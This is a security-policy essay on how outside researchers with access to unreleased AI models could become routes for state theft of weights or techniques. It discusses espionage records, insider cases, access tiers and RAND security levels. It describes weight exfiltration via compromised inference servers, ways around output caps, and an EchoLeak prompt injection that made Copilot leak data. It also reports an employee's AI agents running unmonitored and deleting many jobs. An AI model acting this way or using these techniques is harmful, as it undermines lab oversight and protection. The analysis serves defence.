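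RAND counted two leaks of model weights, which are the closest thing to a record of theft. Both apparently came from outsiders with permission to use the model. Meta had given its model's weights to approved researchers before somebody posted them online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access for its leak. These cases show the risk of handing out copies of the weights, but they provide little evidence about researchers who can only send queries. There is also no sign that a state was behind either leak.

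The usual reply is that most state operations never become public. A spy service that has copied a model gains nothing by announcing it, and the victim may not know or may prefer to keep quiet. How much the clean record counts therefore depends on how often a theft would come to light. Suppose two labs each face the same baseline risk for three years, and each year is independent of the others. With invented figures, the chance that no theft becomes public in that time is:

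| Baseline risk per lab per year | If every theft becomes public | If one theft in ten becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 74% |
| 10% | 53% | 94% |

If every theft became public, a clean record would be 34 times as likely under the lower baseline as under the higher one, which would be strong evidence that the labs are safer than their critics think. If only one theft in ten became public, a clean record would be about 1.3 times as likely under the lower baseline, which would be very weak evidence for it.

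The labs' own disclosures suggest that labs can miss security problems. The vendors' filters were off for almost a year before anyone at Anthropic noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another incident, in which an employee's AI agents ran without permission checks or monitoring on computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. Still, neither incident involved moving terabytes of data out of the company, and Anthropic's limits on outgoing traffic should make such a transfer easier to spot. Secrecy also weakens the evidence against past thefts without providing evidence that any took place.

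### Whether a state would try

A state also has to decide that the weights are worth the effort. RAND estimates that only a handful of projects get OC5-level effort. A zero-day loses much of its value once the victim discovers and patches it, and a failed attempt may lead the lab to close other routes. Even a company with the machines in its own building might hold back. Habryka thought it about 50% likely that at least one of the three cloud companies had a team capable of stealing the weights, but only about 6% likely that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

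The baseline risk is the chance that somebody attempts a theft multiplied by the chance that they succeed, and the published evidence is mostly about the chance of success. Suppose one person expects a serious state operation against a given lab in four years out of five and thinks it would succeed nine times in ten. That gives a baseline of 72%. Another expects an attempt in one year out of five, with even odds of success, and gets 10%. Both could accept everything in the Financial Times story and the well-supported claim that a capable state could break in. But the 20 researchers could add much more risk if the baseline is 10%.

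States are probably becoming more likely to attempt theft, because the models are becoming more valuable. According to Faisal, the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that recent discoveries by leading AI companies pose a significant threat to cryptographic systems. A model that can make such discoveries is an obvious target for a spy agency. Anthropic also has an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it does not plan to release. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and criticises the company for still protecting it only to ASL-3.

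Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as it closes off other ways of getting at its models' abilities. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it more expensive to copy a model through its answers, and a rival that can no longer do so has more reason to steal the weights.

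## How a person with access becomes a way in

A state trying to steal a lab's weights can attack machines, use people, or combine the two. The 20 outside researchers add risk only if an attacker can use one of them, or something they own, to get in. Several ways of doing this don't require the researcher to do anything wrong.

| How the person becomes a route | What the attacker needs | What limits it | Does it grow with headcount? |
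|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment by money or conviction | A willing person and a way to meet them, unless the person volunteers | Few people agree, and each refusal may expose the attacker | Yes, roughly in proportion |
| Coercion | A hold over the person, such as relatives in a country the attacker controls | The victim may go to the lab or the police | Only with the number of people open to pressure |
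| A planted candidate | A loyal agent who can pass as a researcher, and patience | Selection and background checks | With the number of places open to applicants |
| A compromised device or login | A software flaw, a stolen password or a convincing fake message | Devices the lab manages, and a second wall around the weights | Yes, most when everyone's equipment differs |
| An honest mistake | To notice it before the lab does | How much the person has to lose, and how fast credentials expire | Yes, roughly in proportion |
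| Access left open after the work ends | An account or file that nobody has closed or recovered | Expiry dates and the return of equipment | With everyone ever admitted, not only the current group |

### Recruits, volunteers and plants

The longest public record of people who abused their access comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies personnel security. Its database covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015* (Herbig, 2017) compares the 67 who began in 1990 or later with those who began earlier.

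About 59% of the 67 volunteered their services. Foreign intelligence services recruited only 16 of the other 27, and friends or relatives brought in the rest. In Model 2, where the attacker takes the easiest route, a volunteer requires almost no effort. But an attacker can't make someone volunteer, so volunteering is more like the independent chances in Model 1, where each of 20 additional people adds another chance.

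Money was the main or only motive for 37% of the group. Divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause before the United States, accounted for 35%. Among the 50 whose payments are known, 34 received nothing, often because investigators caught them first or they never asked for money. Paying researchers well would therefore do little to deter a large share of potential spies.

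Recruitment can also look like ordinary professional work. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman with a handler in China, met James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, at their country club and offered to pay him for opinion papers. Fondren wrote 30 of them between 1997 and 2008, for $800 to $1,500 each. During that time, he took a Pentagon job and regained a top secret clearance, and some of his later papers contained classified material. Kuo told a second source, a Pentagon weapons analyst, that the information was going to Taiwan. Academics and staff at small non-profits often take paid consulting work, so an approach like Kuo's might not seem suspicious to them.

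Coercion is much rarer in the record. Herbig found it to be the strongest motive in five of the 68 cases that began before 1980 and in none of the 141 since. But the database leaves out foreign citizens and relies on published accounts, which may omit a threat to somebody's parents abroad. The American figures may therefore understate the risk of coercion at a lab whose outside researchers have close family under an authoritarian government.

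Cuba's intelligence service has been good at placing people in the US government. In 1983 it recruited Marta Velazquez, a graduate student in Washington, who then recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. Montes became the top Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years. The service also told another recruit, Kendall Myers, to look for a job with access to classified information, and Myers became a State Department analyst.

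A place on an outside access programme could be quicker to get than a job like that. How easy it is to plant someone depends on how the lab chooses participants. If it invites 20 established researchers by name, a spy service would have to recruit one of them, because it couldn't easily invent a person with ten years of publications. A planted candidate has a better chance if anyone can apply.

### Routes that need no disloyalty

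A loyal researcher with a compromised laptop can be as useful to a thief as a disloyal one. In the TanStack attack, neither OpenAI employee had to take a bribe or even open a suspicious message. An attacker who controls a device can do whatever its owner can, at least until somebody notices. If the owner can only send queries, the attacker is limited to queries too, unless there is another flaw to exploit.

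Honest mistakes usually give away less. A researcher might publish code with an API key still in it, or describe an unreleased technique at a conference. The lab can cancel the key, but it can't undo the disclosure of the technique. Safety researchers may be more likely than most employees to reveal a technique by mistake, because publishing is part of their job.

A person can remain a risk after losing access. Of the 209 spies, 62 held no clearance when they began spying. Ten of these relied on their memory of classified information, and two had kept documents to sell after losing access. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, retired early in 1989, resented the terms, and took home papers on Navy stealth and anti-submarine programmes. He later tried to sell them for $100,000 to buyers who were working for the FBI.

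If a lab admits 20 new researchers a year for five years, and each has access for one year, it ends up with 100 current and former access holders. The 80 former ones could provide a route to the weights only if they still have a working account or a copy, since nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers. All 100 remain possible routes to algorithmic insights, which people can remember.

A list of people with access can also leave out people who pose a risk. Another 21 of the 62 uncleared spies worked with an accomplice who had access. Gwendolyn Myers never held a clearance, but she transcribed the notes and documents that Kendall Myers brought home. A researcher's spouse, housemate or office-mate could be in a similar position.

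### The charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan

On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The case has not gone to trial, so the claims about his conduct are allegations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on about 30 September in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room, where somebody had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research and product plans. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to use it.

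Prosecutors later alleged that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They also alleged that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave for Saudi Arabia, CBS News reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

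Alfozan is charged with intercepting conversations, not with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government. His lawyer told Forlini (2026), in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, that the arrest came as a surprise. In November the defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or work for a foreign government. Prosecutors answered that nobody should assume their investigation is complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government.

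If the allegations are true, being inside the building mattered more than any permission to use a model. A remote researcher could not plant a recorder in a conference room, and would not normally have the internal AI tool that Alfozan allegedly used to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, reports the alleged use of this tool and says that Alfozan was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to hire him for a new AI venture.

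Most of the Reuters story is about how much ordinary OpenAI staff could see. Five people familiar with the company's practices said it kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The repository's size and disorder may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and the messaging service Slack, although OpenAI and one of the five say it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

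OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main repository doesn't contain the model weights. The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that an ordinary engineer could have used the main repository to take many algorithmic insights but not a model. An outside researcher with a staff account would have had the same access, while one with only a query interface would have had none of it.

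### Linwei Ding at Google

A jury has ruled on the other well-documented case, that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding moved more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. An early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to hire him when he began. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the pages to a personal computer. By then he had founded an AI company in China.

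In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit China's government. The trade secret convictions stood. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

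The stolen files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. They would help somebody build such a system, but nothing in the charges suggests that Ding took any model weights.

The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). That helped Ding's defence, but it isn't reassuring about Google's security at the time, because someone with no apparent training or state support took confidential files for about a year. A professional intelligence service running a similar insider would presumably do better.

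Alfozan and Ding were both employees. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023 after the company released its weights to approved outside researchers. But there is no comparable public case of an outside researcher using limited access to steal from a lab. That is only weak evidence that such researchers are safe, because labs have given very few of them access to unreleased models.

### Estimating q from the record of American spies

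In Model 1, q is the yearly chance that one person becomes a working route. The espionage record can supply only one part of q, the chance that a person with access turns traitor. To get q from deliberate betrayal, we have to multiply that by the chance that a traitor with that person's access could get the weights out. This second chance is close to one for somebody who holds a copy and far lower for somebody with a query interface.

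The first number can be estimated in four steps.

1. Of the 67 Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a security clearance at the time. Over 26 years, that is about 1.4 new spies a year.
2. The Federation of American Scientists gives the number of clearance holders as 4.9 million in October 2012, in FAS's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, and just over 4 million at the end of the 2016 fiscal year, according to FAS (2018). Four million is a reasonable round figure.
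3. Dividing 1.4 by 4 million gives one new known spy per 2.8 million holders per year.
4. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the 20 researchers turns in a given year is about one in 140,000.

This figure is almost certainly far too low for a lab. If it were right, the added risk from betrayal would be too small to discuss.

The denominator is the smaller problem. The number of clearance holders in the 1990s is uncertain because the 2012 official count was only the third ever. Many holders also never see classified information. The *2013 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* separates people with access from those who are only eligible for it. If only half of the 4 million had access, the rate would double to one in 1.4 million.

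Undetected spies matter more. Herbig writes that some cases undoubtedly remain secret and others undiscovered. Some take decades to surface. Velazquez started spying in 1983, and the public learned of it in 2013. A competent spy who began in 2014 would probably be missing from a study published in 2017. On the other hand, Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, suggests that technical experts who turn to spying often get caught because they know the subject but not the tradecraft. If so, researchers who spy would escape notice less often than professional agents.

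Most clearance holders know little that a foreign intelligence service would pay for, while everyone with deep access to a frontier model is close to something extremely valuable. Of the 37 cleared spies, 26 held top secret clearances or higher. If half of all cleared spies came from the 1% of holders with the most desirable secrets, the rate of spying in that group would be 50 times the average. Clearance holders have also passed a government background investigation, which most outside researchers have not.

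Three sets of guesses about these corrections give very different answers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual spies for each known one | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Extra interest from foreign services | 5 times | 50 times | 200 times |
| Effect of weaker vetting | None | 3 times | 5 times |
| Chance that one person turns in a year | 1 in 280,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 140 |
| Chance that at least one of 20 turns | 0.007% | 1.1% | 13% |

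The high estimate for one person is 2,000 times the low one, and we can't tell from the espionage record which is closer to the truth. If every traitor could get the weights out, the illustrative q of 0.2% used earlier would fall between the middle and high columns. The middle column would then add about 0.5 percentage points to a baseline of 50%, and about 1 point to a baseline of 5%. If only one traitor in ten could reach the weights, those increases would be a tenth as large.

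In another database, which covers the general population, Nowrasteh counted 1,485 identified spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019. The annual rate was about one in 13.1 million for native-born Americans and one in 2.2 million for foreign-born residents. This sixfold difference is a weak reason for a lab to exclude foreign researchers, because both rates are tiny and the count includes people who sold weapons to drug cartels or broke the embargo on Iran. Nowrasteh concluded that the danger didn't justify broad measures such as a ban on immigration from China.

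Incidents at AI companies suggest higher rates, although these rates measure different things. If five contractors from Anthropic's feedback workforce of about 50,000 were behind the April misuse of Mythos Preview, the rate is one in 10,000, about 280 times the rate for known spies among clearance holders. But they all used the same flaw, so this was really one event, and there is no sign that they were working for a state or trying to steal weights. It does suggest that people loosely attached to an AI company break rules far more often than cleared officials commit detected espionage.

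These figures leave out loyal people whose devices an attacker takes over. The TanStack attackers reached the devices of two OpenAI staff. Assuming OpenAI had 5,000 staff, that is 0.04% in a year, close to the middle estimate for betrayal. Since other break-ins probably went unreported, a compromised laptop may well be a likelier problem than a disloyal researcher, and it is easier for a lab to address.

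### Outside researchers compared with new employees

Whether an outsider is easier to exploit than a new employee depends partly on who controls the equipment. A lab can monitor an employee's laptop and insist on updates, but it usually can't do either for a university's machines. It also can't watch the university's corridors. OpenAI found the recorder within about two days and had camera footage to check, whereas nobody at a lab would know if a stranger had been sitting at an outside researcher's university desk. A lab can remove much of this difference by lending laptops or asking people to work in its offices, but working on site gives them the physical access that Alfozan allegedly exploited.

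Outside researchers usually have access for less time than employees. Ding began copying files three years after joining Google, and Alfozan allegedly planted the recorder 14 months after joining OpenAI. A researcher on a three-month project would have left long before then. A short stay offers less protection if an attacker recruits the researcher before it begins, and it gives colleagues little time to notice a change in the researcher's behaviour.

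Outside researchers' other affiliations add to the risk. John Reece Roth, an emeritus physics professor at the University of Tennessee, ran a laboratory that worked on drones under an Air Force contract. Despite warnings that it was illegal, he put graduate students from China and Iran on the project and emailed documents based on the research to contacts in China. He was convicted in 2008 and sentenced to four years in prison. Sharing work with students and foreign colleagues is normal at a university, so an access agreement may forbid things a researcher does every week. Employees have outside ties too. Ding was negotiating with a start-up, and Alfozan was allegedly in touch with a Saudi royal.

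The record of American spies doesn't show whether outsiders are generally a greater risk than employees. Contractors made up 21% of those who began spying since 1990, up from 11% or 12% in earlier decades. Herbig attributes the rise mainly to the government hiring many more contractors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nobody can tell whether the average contractor became more likely to spy without knowing how many contractors there were in each period.

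Vetting could narrow the gap, but no established system exists for it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. Its agenda includes personnel vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, but the experts didn't rate this among the ten most important priorities. Until such a system exists, a lab has to rely on its own checks for both new employees and outsiders, and it will probably check someone more thoroughly if it expects to employ them for years.

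The largest difference between staff and outside researchers is how much access they get, and on this point outsiders pose less risk. A new engineer gets a staff account, a building pass, internal chat and, at OpenAI until recently, a view of much of the company's research, while an outside researcher may get access to only one model through one channel.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider is five times as likely as a new employee to come under an attacker's control in a given year. If the outsider has access for only three months, and that access is one-tenth as likely to lead a thief to the weights, the outsider adds about an eighth as much risk as an employee who stays all year. If the same outsider has staff-level access for a full year on a personal laptop, the risk is five times the employee's. The lab decides how long the access lasts and how far it reaches, and it can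 reduce the factor of five by supplying the laptop.

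## What each kind of access lets an attacker take

A hijacked account at first lets an attacker do only what its owner could, so a few accounts with deep access can add more risk than many with little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 20 outside researchers has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account or device. If all 20 can only send queries, and one hijacked query account in 1,000 leads a thief to the weights, the group adds about 0.02 percentage points to a low baseline risk of theft. If the lab instead gives copies of the weights to two of them, and half of all hijacked devices yield the file, those two add about one percentage point, or 50 times as much.

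### Queries only

With the most limited kind of access, which evaluators call black-box, a researcher sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. A researcher running heavy automated tests might receive a million tokens a day, or roughly 4 megabytes, so all 20 researchers would receive about 80 megabytes. At that rate, extracting a terabyte would take 34 years, even if every byte of the answers were a piece of the weights file.

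A thief can still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have extracted billions of tokens from American frontier models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They bought access from the developers, cloud providers and resellers that hide the user's identity. They also used a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", to get around geographic restrictions, and their software switched to another route when a developer blocked one. The agencies believe this greatly shortened the companies' development times and reduced their training costs.

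Anyone who can buy an account or use a proxy can collect a public model's answers, so giving accounts to 20 outside researchers makes almost no difference to how easily a rival can distil it. Accounts for an unreleased model aren't for sale, so a researcher's stolen login may be a rival's only way to query it, short of compromising someone at the lab. If the lab releases the model three months later, the thief has gained a three-month head start. If the lab never releases it, as Anthropic plans for its Model 2, the login stays valuable for as long as it works.

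An attacker with a few hijacked accounts can't quickly collect answers on the scale the agencies describe. At a million tokens a day per account, collecting two billion tokens would take five and a half years with one account and 100 days with all 20. A thief who wanted to copy one particular skill might need far fewer tokens.

RAND recommends that an SL3 lab limit the rate of queries from each login and look for patterns that suggest distillation, adding up activity across sessions and users. This is harder with evaluators than with ordinary customers, because evaluators routinely send thousands of similar prompts. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits can also leave evaluators with too few answers for statistically significant results. A lab could instead agree on a quota for each experiment and investigate anything above it.

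An evaluator's stolen login can also be more dangerous than a customer's, because some evaluators test versions of a model that don't refuse harmful requests. A thief could use such a version for a cyberattack without copying anything.

### Partial access to the model's internals

Some research needs more than the model's answers. A researcher may want log-probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next token is, or activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Others want to fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, the deepest kind, while Hurel and colleagues put it in the middle tier, grey-box. Because the labels are ambiguous, a security team needs a list of the operations a researcher can perform.

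Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. That isn't enough to run the model, but it could help a thief who gets the weights some other way.

A lab can offer much of this access without letting anyone read the weights. RAND suggests two functions that would support fine-tuning. One accepts input vectors and returns the output of the model's final layer. The other accepts gradients for that layer, which indicate how its output should change, and returns the matching gradients for the inputs. Someone with a stolen login could call these functions but couldn't request the weights file.

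Small changes to the design can undo this protection. If a function returns a single weight by its position, a thief could call it repeatedly to copy them all. At a million calls a second, copying 500 billion weights would take less than six days. RAND also warns against letting users supply any loss function they like. A loss function is the formula that scores a model's errors during training, and a thief could write one that returns the value of a chosen weight.

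Fine-tuning access creates a risk of sabotage as well as theft. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, because an attacker could remove the model's safety training or plant a hidden behaviour that affects every later user. If the lab gives each researcher a separate copy to modify on the lab's own servers, and never releases those copies, any damage should stay within them.

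### Reading the weights

A researcher who can read the weights directly can copy them as fast as the connection allows. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes two hours and 13 minutes, so a thief with a stolen login could copy the whole file before anyone cancels the login. If the lab has already sent the researcher a copy, cancelling the login doesn't protect that copy.

For this reason, RAND's SL3 measures stop even authorised users from reading the weights directly. That rules out many current ways of working, including the use of popular software for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. RAND offers two alternatives for people who need to run their own code on the weights. In the first, a server accepts code and data through one connection and returns results through another, which might be limited to 400 kilobytes an hour. In the second, the researcher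 works on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. They can view unlimited results on screen there, because RAND assumes people can't carry much away in their heads or on paper.

At SL4, RAND adds a limit on everything that leaves the protected servers, enforced by hardware such as low-bandwidth cables. RAND's example limit is 5% of the size of the weights per year. An attacker who has taken over all the software still can't send data faster than the cable can carry it.

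The table shows how long a theft would take at different rates. The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. Models often work well with their weights stored at lower precision, and even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

| Way out | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
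| Uncapped connection, 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| SL3 example, 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL4 example, 5% of a terabyte per year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 20 researchers, 1 gigabyte each per month | 4 years 2 months | 5 months |

The example SL4 cap allows more data out than the example SL3 cap, but it covers every connection, while the SL3 cap covers only one kind of interface. A thief could bypass the SL3 cap if an uncapped interface had a flaw.

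The last row shows a more flexible arrangement that RAND suggests for SL3, in which each approved researcher has a monthly quota. Under this arrangement, a thief who controls more accounts can take data faster. A thief with one account would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes, while a thief with 50 would need two months. RAND therefore wants a firm limit on the number of accounts with a quota and gives 50 as an example. If all the researchers instead share a single cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, 20 hijacked accounts can't remove data any faster than one.

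The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Who is right must depend partly on what the servers are for. A service that sends the public a terabyte of answers a day would reach a yearly limit of 50 gigabytes in 72 minutes, but the 20 researchers' queries would stay under it, at about 29 gigabytes a year. A lab could therefore put an unreleased model behind a limit that would make a public product impossible, provided that its own staff's use also fits under the limit or runs on other servers, which would need their own protection.

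### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A busy public service needs a different defence, because an attacker could hide the weights in its answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has taken over the server that runs the model. The attacker makes the server encode pieces of the weights in its choice of words, and an accomplice outside collects the answers and reassembles the weights.

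This is one way someone with only a query account could help steal a model. Any customer of a public model could be the accomplice. For an unreleased model, the attacker would need one of the few existing accounts, and a researcher's stolen login would be enough. But the 20 researchers' traffic would take 34 years to carry a terabyte, or more than three years to carry 100 gigabytes. The attack is a much more serious threat if the compromised server also answers the public.

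Rinberg and colleagues' defence relies on a language model's word choices being almost entirely repeatable. The model picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the lab records the seed, a second, trusted server can rerun a random sample of the answers and check that the tokens match. Even without tampering, reruns differ slightly because of rounding in the hardware, and in the experiments about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible value. To avoid detection, an attacker has to hide the stolen data within those differences.

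The team tested this on four openly available models, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity to carry stolen data without being detected, with a false alarm rate below 1%. That slows a theft by a factor of more than 200, so for a one-terabyte model sending out about a terabyte of answers a day, the minimum time to steal it rises from about one day to more than 200 days.

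Two hundred days would give a security team time to notice the break-in by other means, but if the useful part of the model is only a tenth of the file, the time falls to about 20 days. The guarantee also depends on a trustworthy checking server, logs that nobody can alter, and a sample the attacker can't predict. It doesn't apply if the attacker can get data off the server another way. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that leave more room for hidden data, and their tests didn't cover speculative decoding, an increasingly common way of speeding up a model's answers.

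### An AI research worker on the lab's machines

Safety researchers also want to use unreleased models as research assistants that write code, run it, read the results and try again. The risk depends heavily on where the code runs. If it runs on the researcher's own computers, the lab sends out only text, and the risk is about the same as with any other query account.

If the code runs on the lab's machines, a thief with the researcher's login can run programs inside the lab, which is what many break-ins set out to achieve. What the thief can take depends on what those machines can reach, which might include source code, stored passwords or the servers that hold the weights. The thief could copy this data out at full network speed unless the lab has capped the connection. Hacktron's team followed a similar path at OpenAI, from employees' accounts to a code repository.

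The attacker may not need a login. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them. Hurel and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot send private data to an outside server. A research assistant that reads web pages and downloads other people's code could pick up similar instructions. This risk grows as the assistant reads more outside material and can use more systems, so one researcher with a very active assistant could add more risk than 19 who only ask questions.

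RAND's server with a cap on outgoing data would limit the damage here as well. A cap of 400 kilobytes an hour lets out about 100,000 tokens of text in that time, which is enough for a written report but far too little for large files of activations. The lab would also have to keep passwords off the server and block its connections to other internal systems, or a thief could use the server to reach a machine without a cap.

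### How RUSI's experts rated the risks

Hurel and colleagues published the most systematic comparison of these kinds of access, the Access–Risk Matrix, in May 2026. They developed it in late 2025 through three online workshops with 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff from frontier labs. Google supported the project. The table gives some of the matrix's ratings.

| Type of access | Model theft | Rebuilding the model from know-how | Stolen credentials | Access that continues too long |
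|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Tools and code execution | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | High | High |

A "high" rating means the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main mechanism. Neither rating estimates how likely a theft is, so nobody can convert "medium" into a value of q. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect them to change with the context.

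The theft column also combines losses of very different sizes. Hurel and colleagues count distillation as model theft, so the medium rating for queries mostly covers the risk that an attacker builds an imitation of the model, while the high rating for reading internals includes the risk of an exact copy. The second row also gives the same rating to a researcher who sees a few selected activations and one who can read every weight. With an interface like RAND's, the first researcher's theft risk is probably much closer to a query user's than the shared rating suggests.

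Hurel and colleagues also found that access which looks low-risk can make a worse attack possible. An attacker might use a limited account to learn about the lab's systems and then try to gain more permissions. Tools and code execution, for example, have no theft rating of their own, but a backdoor in a tool connected to the model could give an attacker a lasting foothold. This supports the security team's view that a query account isn't automatically harmless. The paper doesn't show how often an attacker could get from such an account to the weights, and many of its real-world examples don't involve outside evaluators.

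### Techniques that fit in a conversation

Output caps protect weights because weights are large, but they do little to protect algorithmic insights, which can be tiny. At 400 kilobytes an hour, an attacker could copy out a page of notes in less than half a minute and a 30,000-line training program in about three hours. The isolated room doesn't help much either, since a researcher can walk out remembering how something works.

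Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that insights have no natural "size defense", because some of the most important ideas in AI are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The experts they consulted thought it highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the best-resourced states, to get such ideas through people.

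A stolen technique can also stay useful for longer than a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published could have used it to improve every later model they trained, though they wouldn't have gained a working model from the theft. Other techniques lose their value within weeks because a rival discovers them independently or something better replaces them.

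How much an outside researcher could leak in this way depends mostly on what the lab explains to them. In Hurel and colleagues' matrix, training data rates high for helping someone rebuild a model, and queries rate low. A researcher who can only query the model but has been briefed in detail on its training could therefore give away more know-how than one who studies its activations through a restricted interface without a briefing. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several AI companies might unintentionally pass on what they have learned.

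If the lab withholds the briefing, the evaluation suffers, because researchers use details of training and earlier tests to interpret their results and find what the lab has missed. For a dangerous-capability test, the lab could describe its safeguards and its own test results without explaining the training methods that give it an advantage over its rivals.

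## Why high-security systems count every person

The security team's argument is strongest at a lab that has already closed the easy technical routes to theft. Each technical fix raises the share of the remaining risk that comes from people and the connections the lab has approved for them. RAND warns that spending more on defence against one category of attack, such as unauthorised code, doesn't make up for a gap in another, such as human intelligence.

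Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 40% chance per year of succeeding through a lab's technical routes and a separate 4% chance through the 40 people with access. Halving the number of people with access lowers the total risk only from 42.4% to 41.2%. If the lab first reduces the technical risk to 1%, halving that number lowers the total from about 5% to 3%. Adding 20 outsiders with the same access would raise it from 5% to about 7%.

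A recruiter can also use people who are loyal to the company. RAND points out that spies can hide who they work for and invent a purpose that suits the target's beliefs. A recruiter might tell someone who wants AI progress to slow down that the plan would slow it, or tell someone who thinks the company is too secretive that the plan would make it more open. Quite a few safety researchers have published views like these, so a recruiter could use their writing to choose a story.

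### What RAND asks for at SL3, SL4 and SL5

RAND's main theme for SL3 is shrinking the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could use to get in. RAND describes reducing the number of people with access to the weights as critical for limiting insider risk. This also helps against outsiders, because a hacker has fewer accounts to hijack and fewer employees to impersonate.

RAND's SL3 limits depend on the type of access. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a server with capped output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. These limits are expert judgements rather than calculated figures, and there is no limit on people who only send queries. The 20 outside researchers therefore don't count towards any limit if they only have query accounts, but they take up 20 of the 50 places on the isolated network if they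 need to use it.

| Level | People | Isolation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Caps of 100, 50 and 20; no outside service may access the weights; extensive screening every six months | A few central stores, on machines with no less-secure uses | Staff check samples of activity; software flags anomalies |
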